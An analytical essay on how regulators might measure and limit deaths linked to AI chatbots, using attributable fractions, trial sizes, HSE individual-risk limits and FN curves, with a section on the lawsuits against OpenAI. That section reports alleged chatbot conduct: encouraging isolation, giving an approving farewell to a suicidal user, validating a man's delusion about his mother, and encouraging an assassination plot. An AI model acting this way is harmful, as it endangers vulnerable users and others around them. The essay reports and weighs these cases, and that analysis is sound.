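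#### Greenland and Robins's objection

In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that the usual formula leaves out some cases in which the exposure played a part. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains their distinction between etiologic cases, in which the exposure helped cause the illness at the time it occurred, and excess cases, in which the illness would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. Every excess case is also etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases, because an exposure may only bring forward an illness that would have occurred later in the study.

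*Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of workers who develop asthma during a study after exposure to a workplace allergen. Some of them might have developed it later in the same study without the allergen. The formula leaves out these cases, even though the allergen made the workers ill sooner. So it tends to understate the share of cases in which the exposure had a role, by an unknown amount.

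Suppose that, besides the 16,000 extra deaths, the chatbot brings forward another 20,000 (an invented figure) by a few months within the same year. The yearly total is still 96,000 and the attributable fraction still 17%, but the chatbot has contributed to 36,000 of the deaths, or 37.5%. According to Höfler, courts count an event as caused if it would otherwise have happened later or not at all. By that standard, 17% is too low. Höfler calls it a common fallacy to treat the attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a given case. Correcting the figure would require a model of how the illness develops, which researchers rarely have.

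So a low attributable fraction can't show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. More evidence about the person who died might raise or lower the probability that it did.

#### Which exposure, and removed how

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, objects to the common reading of an attributable fraction as the harm a regulator could prevent. Levine argues that preventable harm depends on what anyone could actually do to remove the exposure, which better data or statistical models cannot determine. The paper followed a public controversy over how many deaths to attribute to obesity.

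In a similar example from Höfler, a lifelong smoker dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, he would also have had a lower risk of heart disease and might have lived for many more years. But if chemotherapy had cured the cancer, his other risks would have remained, and he might have gained much less. The number of years he lost to the cancer therefore depends on which of these alternatives his life is compared with.

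Banning the hypothetical service would prevent all 16,000 extra deaths only if its former users went back to the baseline risk. Some would switch to another chatbot, which might be more dangerous. An age limit or a better response to users in crisis would prevent a different number, so a regulator has to estimate the effect of each measure separately.

### What a trial can detect

Random assignment solves the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot, because chance decides which group each person joins. The difficulty is that suicide is rare. For an outcome with probability *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

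*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The first two numbers are conventional values that give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With a baseline of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, detecting a 10% rise means comparing 0.00010 with 0.00011, so *n* is roughly 16 million people per group for a one-year trial. Even then, the expected difference would be about 165 deaths between groups with well over 1,600 each.

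A 20% rise is easier to detect and would take a trial with about 4.3 million people per group. But researchers can't stop the comparison group from using chatbots. If half of that group used another product with the same effect, the measured difference would halve and the trial would need about 18 million people per group.

A company with 800 million users could compare two versions of its chatbot using 32 million of them, or 4%. Companies routinely test new features this way. To count deaths, though, the company would have to link its accounts to death records in many countries, and it could not ethically assign people to a version it believed was more dangerous. It could test a new safeguard against the current version, as long as it did not yet know which was better.

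Most trials therefore measure something more common than death. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger ones, a four-week experiment with 981 adults run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. At the baseline rate used above, about one in 130 trials of that size and length would include a suicide. The researchers instead used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

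The researchers asked every participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three types of conversation. Some participants discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, others discussed a set impersonal topic, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

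The differences between groups were small. At the same amount of daily use, participants who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Those assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignment had changed. Participants assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text.

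The finding most relevant to a harm threshold is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and showed more dependence and compulsive use. The association held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and their use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. Fang and colleagues call the association a correlation, but they also write that long daily use can "reinforce" negative outcomes, which is more than the design can show.

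Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Since every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations. To measure the effect of heavy use, they would have to assign some people to use the chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes. They would also need a group without a chatbot to measure the effect of using one at all.

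### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

Chatbots may also prevent harm. They reduced loneliness in some short studies, and they may help prevent suicide, according to research that Fang and colleagues cite. In their own trial, software classified an average of 23% of the text chatbot's messages as reminding participants of the value of human relationships, and 27% as reminding them to look after themselves emotionally. The Danish psychiatric records described almost as many patients who seemed to benefit from chatbots as patients who seemed to be harmed.

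This evidence is about as weak as the evidence of harm. A message that recommends seeing friends doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice. The benefits to one group of Danish patients also don't offset the harms to the other, because one person's relief from loneliness doesn't undo another's delusions. A prevented death is also harder to observe than a caused one. If a good conversation helps someone through a bad night, there is no hospital admission, lawsuit or news story, and the person may never mention it.

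If a chatbot causes some deaths and prevents others, its gross harm is the number it causes, and its net harm is that number minus the number it prevents. Suppose the hypothetical service causes 5,000 suicides a year and prevents 5,000 others (invented figures, replacing the relative risk of 1.2). The total stays at 80,000 and the relative risk is 1, so a perfect trial would find no effect, although 5,000 people had died because of the service.

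Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show how little a trial can reveal about gross harm. A trial shows how often each outcome occurs in each group, but not what outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment. In their invented example, one-sixth of patients with latent tuberculosis die if left untreated, and the rest stay as they are. With strong antibiotics, nobody dies and half the patients are cured, but the other half develop a highly drug-resistant form of the disease. If each step on a scale of outcomes from death to full cure counts equally, the average result is the same with and without the drug. Yet the drug leaves between a third and a half of the patients worse off than they would have been without it, and the trial data can't narrow that range.

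Whether prevented deaths may offset caused ones is disputed. Sawant and Stensrud favour judging treatments by their average result, partly because counting the people made worse off can rank treatments inconsistently. In their example, a strong antibiotic is at least as good as no treatment by this measure, and a weaker antibiotic is at least as good as the strong one, but the weaker one leaves at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A regulator who compared each new version of a chatbot only with the last one could likewise approve a version that leaves most users worse off than having no chatbot. Counting people also ignores how much worse off each person is.

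The main argument against offsetting is that the people saved and the people killed are different people. Under HSE's equity criterion, a benefit to one person can't make up for another's loss of protection. A patient who takes a risky drug has usually heard about the risk from a doctor and accepted it in the hope of benefiting personally, whereas a lonely teenager who opens a homework app hasn't been told about the risk or agreed to take it.

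Much of the disagreement disappears if the regulator compares the service with other possible versions of it, as well as with having no service. Suppose the company could offer either of two alternatives (all figures are invented).

| | Suicides caused | Suicides prevented | Total among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Current version | 5,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Version with better crisis responses | 1,000 | 4,500 | 76,500 |
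| Version that refuses to discuss suicide | 500 | 1,000 | 79,500 |

The current version looks harmless compared with no chatbot, but 3,500 more people die each year than would with the version that responds better in a crisis, so even a regulator who accepts offsetting has a reason to demand the change. A regulator who looked only at deaths caused would choose the version that refuses to discuss suicide, and 3,000 more people would die than with the better crisis responses. Total deaths are therefore the better guide to choosing between versions, but they don't settle whether it is fair to leave 1,000 people to die from a product that helps others. If those people belonged to an identifiable group, the equity argument would still apply. In practice, a trial could estimate only the last column.

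### How the lawsuits argue causation

People who sue a chatbot company have to prove that it caused harm to a particular person, and they use transcripts, establish the order of events and rule out other explanations to do so. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes how plaintiffs apply familiar claims such as product liability, negligence and wrongful death to conversations. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

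The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Morrin describes his months of exchanges with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, his family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT formed a relationship with him while drawing him away from the people who supported him. They also allege that his decline followed a predictable pattern, and that OpenAI's systems tracked it but did not stop it. Their account of how ChatGPT contributed to the harm also identifies a point at which OpenAI could have acted.

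OpenAI replied that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The earlier thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they don't rule out the chatbot as a cause. If a chatbot is dangerous mainly to people who are already vulnerable, most of the people it harms will have a history like this. The referrals are also compatible with either account, since the same chatbot could give good advice one day and harmful advice another.

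Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, argue by elimination. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. The strength of this argument depends on how thorough the search for other causes was, and people can hide distress from everyone around them, as Sophie Rottenberg did. Still, deterioration soon after the conversations begin is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed if the person was previously healthy than if they were already in crisis.

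Transcripts document these cases unusually well, but they don't show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. At about four in the morning on the day he died, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot answered with an approving farewell. He may have made up his mind by then, or a different answer might have stopped him, and the transcript would be the same either way.

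Many of the suits blame the product's design rather than any single reply. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that deliberate design decisions behind GPT-4o led to Alice Carrier's death. It begins with the title the model gave her chats about attempting suicide, "Trying Again Together". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody programs a language model's individual replies, so the usual legal analysis of a defective design may not fit. To support a design claim, the plaintiffs may have to show that a feasible safeguard would have changed the conversation, and that this change would have altered the outcome.

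Suits over violence add another person's decision to the causal chain. After a man named Soelberg killed his mother and himself, one suit alleged that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court that accepted this defence could dismiss the case without deciding whether the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

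The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says. Strict product liability would not apply to a service. OpenAI also asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause one of the two suits over the Soelberg killings because of the state proceedings, but the judge refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

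In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, and in 2025 it let some of those claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused the death of Garcia's son.

State governments have taken a different approach. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of deception, for making unfounded claims that its harmful products were safe. That charge depends less on what caused any one death. A state could show that the claims were false with evidence about users in general, including a relative risk far too low to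 decide an individual case.

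## Limits on each person's risk of death

A regulator who knows roughly how many deaths a chatbot causes each year can divide that figure by the number of users and compare the result with a limit on individual risk. HSE sets the upper limit on the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for people outside the industry who have not chosen to take the risk. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between those limits, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

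### Where the numbers came from

HSE started from the risks that people in Britain already ran. In 1992 it estimated that 1 in 1,000 was about the highest risk of death that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots and divers, faced more. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that this limit, 1 in 10,000, matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, 1 in a million, was about the risk of electrocution at home. HSE judged that a risk this small does not worry people or change their behaviour, as long as they get some benefit and someone maintains the precautions.

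According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed much the same upper limit for nuclear power, also based on the risks people accept in everyday life. This agreement supports the limit less than it seems to, because both figures are based on what people tolerate, and people may tolerate a danger only because they can't avoid it. British roads are safer than they were in 1992, so the same reasoning would now produce a stricter limit.

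HSE calls its figures "merely guidelines" and says the upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also asks for lower risks when an industry can achieve them. After a public inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C power station, HSE adopted 1 in 100,000 as its benchmark for the risk to the public from new nuclear stations, because new stations could meet it. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

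Guidelines can become targets. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers complain that the nuclear sector has come to interpret HSE's terms too cautiously. They object to a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government's promised expert panel was due to clarify those terms by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the clarified definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

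### What the limits allow

For the hypothetical service with 800 million users, an annual limit of 1 in a million on each person's risk of death would allow 800 deaths a year, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 80,000. A limit on individual risk does not limit total deaths, which grow with the number of people exposed. This matters less for a chemical works. If it exposed 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would kill one of them every ten years on average, and HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once.

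The public limit also looks lax compared with the ordinary suicide rate. The invented baseline of 100 suicides per million users a year is 1 in 10,000, so the service could double the suicide rate among its users before it reached the limit. With a relative risk of 1.2, it would cause 16,000 deaths a year, a risk of 1 in 50,000 for the average user, which is a fifth of the limit. The company would still have to adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard, but HSE's numbers alone would not rule out the service.

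A regulator could detect a breach of the upper limit. Detecting a rise from 100 to 200 deaths per million would take about 235,000 people in each group for a year, by the formula for trial size given earlier. Testing a service against the lower boundary is practically impossible, because one extra death per million is a rise of 1%. Detecting that would take about 1.6 billion people in each group, twice the number who use the service.

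Some rules also limit the total risk to the public. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists the American limits for space launches, which allow each launch a risk of 1 in 10,000 to the public as a whole and 1 in a million to the most endangered individual. A hundred people at the individual limit would use up the whole public allowance. If a regulator gave the hypothetical service the same public allowance for a year, it could cause only one death in 10,000 years, and the average user's risk could be no more than 1 in 8 trillion. No chatbot company could show that its risk was that low, so a limit on total deaths would have to be chosen for a service of this size.

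### The most exposed users

Suppose the service causes 800 deaths a year, or 1 per million users, but all of them occur among 1.2 million vulnerable people (an invented figure). Those people's annual risk is 1 in 1,500, nearly seven times the public limit, while everyone else's is zero. The average risk still looks acceptable, and the company could halve it by signing up another 800 million healthy users, without making anyone safer.

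HSE rejected a limit on workers' average risk for a similar reason. The Hinkley Point inquiry had suggested an average of 1 in 5,000 for the workers on a plant. HSE objected that the average would depend on whom the operator counted, for example whether it included contractors or staff who do not work with radiation.

HSE's remedy is to judge the risk to a hypothetical person in the most exposed group. Its examples for a nuclear site are a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the site's discharges, and someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release. Inspectors also check whether real people fit these profiles, and may require stricter measures if the existing ones would not protect them. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a 14-year-old who talks to it every night, an adult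 in a suicidal crisis, or someone who never uses it, such as the mother of a user who has delusions about her.

Vulnerability to a chatbot is harder to measure than distance from a reactor. A company knows how long each person uses its product and may know their age, but it seldom knows their diagnosis. The type of product is only a rough guide to risk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a study by a Singapore government agency and the research group FAR.AI, compared how chatbots respond to people in suicidal crisis. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per trial, and general models averaged 5.0. But one general model, Grok 4.3, was in the same high-harm tier as the companion apps.

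The company might define the vulnerable group as everyone its detector flags. The detector in the earlier example flags 90% of vulnerable users, so the flagged group would include about 720 of the 800 deaths. The group would contain nearly 9.1 million people, most of them flagged by mistake, so its average risk would be about 1 in 12,600, just inside the public limit. A less accurate detector would flag more people by mistake, which would lower the average risk further and make the service look safer.

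The example also assumes that the same 1.2 million people are vulnerable all year. If different people made up the group each week, about 62 million would pass through it in a year, and each would face a risk of about 1 in 78,000, well within the limit. HSE's method fixes the hypothetical person's exposure in advance, partly so that an employer can't lower the calculated risk by regularly replacing the workers who face it. Under this method, a hypothetical user who stayed in crisis all year would face a risk of 1 in 1,500, however quickly real users came and went.

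A critic of the company could instead inflate the risk by defining the group ever more narrowly. A group that contained only the people who died would have a risk of 100%. The regulator therefore has to define the group before counting the deaths, using something observable that plausibly raises the risk.

In the British gas case described earlier, HSE took firm enforcement action against negligent landlords even though the average risk, 1 in 1,510,000 a year, was already below the broadly acceptable boundary. That average covered the entire population of Great Britain, and the risk to the landlords' tenants was higher. HSE gave no separate figure for the tenants and hardly needed one, because a missing safety check showed who was in danger and which landlord was responsible. A chatbot regulator could also act despite a low average risk once there was an agreed safeguard and a way to detect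 when a company neglected it.

### Whether users choose the risk

The public limit is for people who have a risk imposed on them, and people accept much greater risks that they choose themselves. HSE put the yearly risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100, a hundred times the public limit. A chatbot company could argue that its users, like climbers, have chosen the activity and can stop whenever they like. This would be a reason for a looser limit but not for an exemption from regulation, since governments also regulate voluntary risks that affect enough people, such as those of traffic.

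Climbers know that a fall could kill them, but few people open a chatbot expecting any danger, and many do so for reasons unrelated to the conversations that later harm them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EUDAIMONIA* that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for help with homework, and they cite other reports of people who adopted chatbots for practical tasks and later used them for emotional or social needs. These people chose freely to use a chatbot, but they chose it as a homework aid or a work tool.

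Some adults do make an informed choice. Huang and colleagues propose default rules against chatbot behaviour that encourages intimacy or dependence, but would let an informed adult override them, for example by explicitly asking for role-play. A regulator could reasonably treat such a person more like a worker, who accepts some risk in return for pay. The classification matters because the vulnerable users' risk of 1 in 1,500 is above the limit for the public but below the limit for workers.

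The argument from choice is weakest for minors. British regulations of 1998 banned the employment of people under 18 in certain jobs with high exposure to lead, so even teenagers willing to take the risk could not do those jobs. HSE also applies different criteria when it advises on building schools near a chemical plant, because children are more vulnerable than the occupants of ordinary housing. A teenager's decision to use a chatbot is therefore a poor reason to apply a looser limit than the public one.

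Adults in crisis are harder to classify. Most are legally free to make their own decisions, but someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality is in a poor position to weigh a risk, and someone who depends on the chatbot may find it hard to stop. If the regulator treats their use as imposed, the stricter limit applies. The company might then meet the limit by shutting these users out, which could be more dangerous for those who have no one else to talk to. In the previous section's invented comparison, the version that refused to discuss suicide led to 3,000 more deaths than the version that responded well.

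Users can also put other people at risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists the Connecticut man who killed his mother, and a 21-year-old in Britain whose Replika chatbot encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. People in the position of these two women have the risk imposed on them.

### The product-recall norm

In consumer-product safety, by contrast, a few deaths linked to a product can be enough to take it off the market. In 2021, Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills in the United States after a six-year-old died and users reported dozens of other accidents. The case for such a recall rests on a dangerous defect, and the regulator does not have to show that the yearly risk to users exceeds a limit.

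British regulators have sometimes taken a similar approach. After four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that sell certain adventure activities. Its consultation document acknowledged that few people had died, and that governments normally reserve licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers. HSE attributes the decision to the very high standard of care that society expects of organisations working with young people.

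Chatbots arguably already meet this standard for a recall. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used incident records to count individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide and self-harm linked to chatbots. After removing duplicates, it found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The true number is almost certainly higher, since OpenAI alone faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025.

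Companies can reply that the norm ignores scale. The treadmill case involved one death per 125,000 machines, whereas four people harmed among 800 million users would be one in 200 million. If the hypothetical service killed one user in 100 million a year, a hundredth of the broadly acceptable boundary, it would still cause eight deaths and might face a recall every year. A competitor with a million users could be ten times as dangerous to each user and would cause only one death every ten years on average.

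The norm also leaves out benefits. HSE observes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives, for example by providing heat and light and running life-support machines. A company whose chatbot prevented suicides could make the same defence, although the evidence that chatbots do so is still weak.

Both replies are stronger objections to banning a chatbot than to repairing it. A company can replace a faulty version with a safer one overnight, and its users keep most of the benefits. A fault in one model can reach all 800 million users at once, so scale then becomes a reason to act quickly. But the deaths alone do not prove a fault. Even without the service, 80,000 of its users would die by suicide each year, so some people will have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died whether or not it influenced them. A few linked deaths are a good reason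 to examine the transcripts, and the case for a recall would depend on what investigators found in them.

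## FN curves and the problem of what counts as one event

A limit on individual risk does not limit total deaths, so regulators of industrial hazards often also draw an FN curve, which shows how frequently an installation might kill many people at once. To draw one for a chatbot, a regulator would have to decide which deaths belong to the same event.

### Building a curve

An analyst lists the accidents an installation could have, how often each is likely to happen and how many people it would kill. The analyst then adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident, to get F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The table shows the calculation for a chemical works, using only invented figures.

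| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency | F (N or more deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 100 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Explosion | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.00048 |
| Fire | 5 | 0.001 | 0.00148 |
| Pipe leak | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00648 |

The fire would happen once in 1,000 years. Accidents that kill five or more people would happen about once in 680 years, because the explosion and the toxic cloud also count.

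On a graph, F descends in steps as N increases. Analysts usually make both axes logarithmic so that common small accidents and very rare large ones fit on the same page. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains that the area under the curve, measured on linear scales, equals the expected number of deaths a year. For the chemical works this is 0.026, or one death about every 38 years. The toxic cloud contributes as much to that total as the explosion, although it happens one-fifth as often.

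Analysts can take the frequencies of familiar accidents from records, as HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* did for road, rail and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. They have to estimate the frequencies of disasters that have never happened at a particular site.

### Criterion lines and their slopes

A criterion line sets a limit on the graph, and an installation passes if no part of its curve rises above it. HSE gives a single reference point instead of a complete line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the remaining risk there to be just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the danger to the surrounding population and the operators had made improvements. The reference point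 therefore records one political decision, which HSE then extended to other sites. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from within HSE, reported that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 or so major-hazard sites exceeded it.

To judge accidents of other sizes, a regulator has to draw a line through the point and choose its slope. With a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and the line through HSE's point is F = 0.01/N. With a slope of −2, the deadlier accident must be a hundred times as rare, and the line is F = 0.5/N². The chemical works compares with the two lines as follows.

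| Deaths (N) | F for the works | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00648 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00148 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.00048 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 |
| 100 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The works passes at a slope of −1. It fails at a slope of −2 because the toxic cloud is 1.6 times as frequent as the line allows. But the steeper line allows small accidents much more often, including one that kills a single person every two years. A line's overall strictness depends on both its slope and where the regulator anchors it. The Netherlands has used a slope of −2 for hazardous installations, but with a much lower anchor. Its line, F = 0.001/N², is 500 times as strict at 50 deaths as HSE's reference point.

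A slope steeper than −1 expresses extra aversion to large accidents, because it treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows how quickly this aversion grows. At a slope of −2, each death in a 100-death accident counts 100 times as much as a lone death, so the whole accident counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. If preventing a lone death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. At a slope of −3, the loss is 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the yearly output of the world economy.

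A disaster may do damage beyond the deaths, which would justify some extra weight. Høj recommends estimating those indirect consequences separately, because a steep line assigns them a value nobody has checked.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that the lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. The verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Høj gives an example using the line F = 0.01/N. If a site has only one possible accident and its curve touches the line at that point, it has 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another site, whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths, has 0.075. Both sites just pass, but the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

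The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example where the limit for each system is F = 1/N. One system has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every hundred years that kills 100. Both are exactly at their limits. The limit for the two together should be 2/N, because each system has its own allowance. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, they are at 50% of the limit. The pair appears to be well within its limit, although neither system has become safer.

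If the regulator instead counted the pair as one system and kept the limit at 1/N, the pair would exceed it by 10%. The same equipment could therefore pass or fail depending on how the regulator divided it into systems.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents weighted by their probability. In the example, each system causes one expected death a year, so two systems that just meet a limit of one death each also just meet a combined limit of two. A regulator could still give large accidents extra weight, but would have to say how much.

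The weights for this alternative are hard to choose. HSE observed that people disagree about how to compare a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause, and that no generally agreed weights exist. It acknowledged that FN curves also have drawbacks, but found them helpful "if used sensibly". O'Donnell mentions the concern that the curves are poor decision tools, which I. L. Hirst considered in a 1998 paper, but sees no significant disadvantages in using them.

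The best defence of FN curves is that they show information that an average loses. A site with 0.026 expected deaths a year might have frequent small leaks or a remote chance of a catastrophe, which call for different precautions. O'Donnell describes a scheme in which comparison lines divide the graph into four bands that guide the regulator's initial advice. Inconsistent verdicts do less damage under this scheme than they would if a site had to close whenever its curve crossed a line.

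HSE moved towards its critics' view on aversion to scale. A review that O'Donnell cites found little evidence that society objects to large accidents simply because they are large. People react more strongly to accidents they dread, that seem to warn of future dangers, or for which a business or government may be to blame. A later report for HSE found some support for considering scale in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the numbers.

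HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, therefore preferred using expected deaths to giving large accidents any explicit extra weight. It assumed a slope of −1 through the 50-death point and calculated an upper boundary of 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years. This equals 0.075 deaths a year, the same as Høj's figure for a curve that follows the line all the way down. The guidance also said that HSE's policy was not to enforce safety improvements on grounds of societal risk alone, but it encouraged operators to make the cheaper ones voluntarily.

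### Eight hundred deaths, counted three ways

Suppose the hypothetical service causes 800 deaths a year, the total at the broadly acceptable boundary. The line with a slope of −1 allows an installation one single-death event per century. If the 800 deaths are separate events, the service exceeds this limit 80,000-fold. The excess is the same if they count as one yearly event, because the line allows an event of that size only once in 80,000 years. The table adds an intermediate case and the results for the steeper line.

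| How the regulator groups the deaths | Times over the limit, slope −1 | Times over the limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 events with 1 death each | 80,000 | 1,600 |
| 16 events with 50 deaths each | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 event with 800 deaths | 80,000 | 1,280,000 |

At a slope of −2, regrouping the same deaths changes the result by a factor of 800. O'Donnell warns that measures that give extra weight to large accidents invite "salami slicing", in which an operator divides a hazard into smaller pieces that look better separately. A chatbot company could do this without physically changing its product, just by persuading the regulator that each death was a separate event.

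The service fails however the regulator counts events, but for a smaller service the result might depend on the count. A competitor with 250,000 users and the same risk per user would cause one death every four years on average. At a slope of −2, it would be at half the limit if the deaths happened separately. If they came from a fault that killed 50 people every 200 years, the average would be the same, but the competitor would be at 25 times the limit.

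A slope of −1 avoids this problem only when all the events are the same size. If 400 of the service's deaths happened separately and the other 400 in a single event each year, the service would exceed the line by at most about 40,000-fold, at both ends of the curve. The total is still 800 deaths, but this maximum has halved, which is the flaw Evans and Verlander identified.

Expected deaths do not have this flaw, because the total is the same however the deaths are grouped. The service's 800 deaths a year are about 10,700 times the boundary of 0.075 in the withdrawn guidance. The regulator would still have to decide which deaths to add together, because that boundary was meant for a single site.

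### The company, the version or the update

HSE's criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, which HSE defines as one "from which risk is assessed as a whole". To use that definition, an assessor must already know what to count as one activity, and for a chatbot there are several possibilities.

Choosing the company would match legal responsibility, since the company controls the product and can change it. It would also give the company the same allowance whether it had a thousand users or a billion. The company could reasonably object that HSE meant the limit for a site beside a housing estate, not for a service that reaches a tenth of humanity. If it divided its users into 80,000 groups of 10,000 and called each group an installation, each would cause 0.01 deaths a year and exactly meet the limit at a slope of −1. A regulator could prevent this by scaling the allowance to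 the number of users. But 0.01 deaths per 10,000 users is an average risk of 1 in a million, so the scaled allowance would in effect be an individual-risk limit, and total deaths could again grow without a cap.

Another possibility is to count each version of a model separately, because its users share a possible cause of harm. But versions change quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If each version had its own allowance, a company could get more allowances by updating more often.

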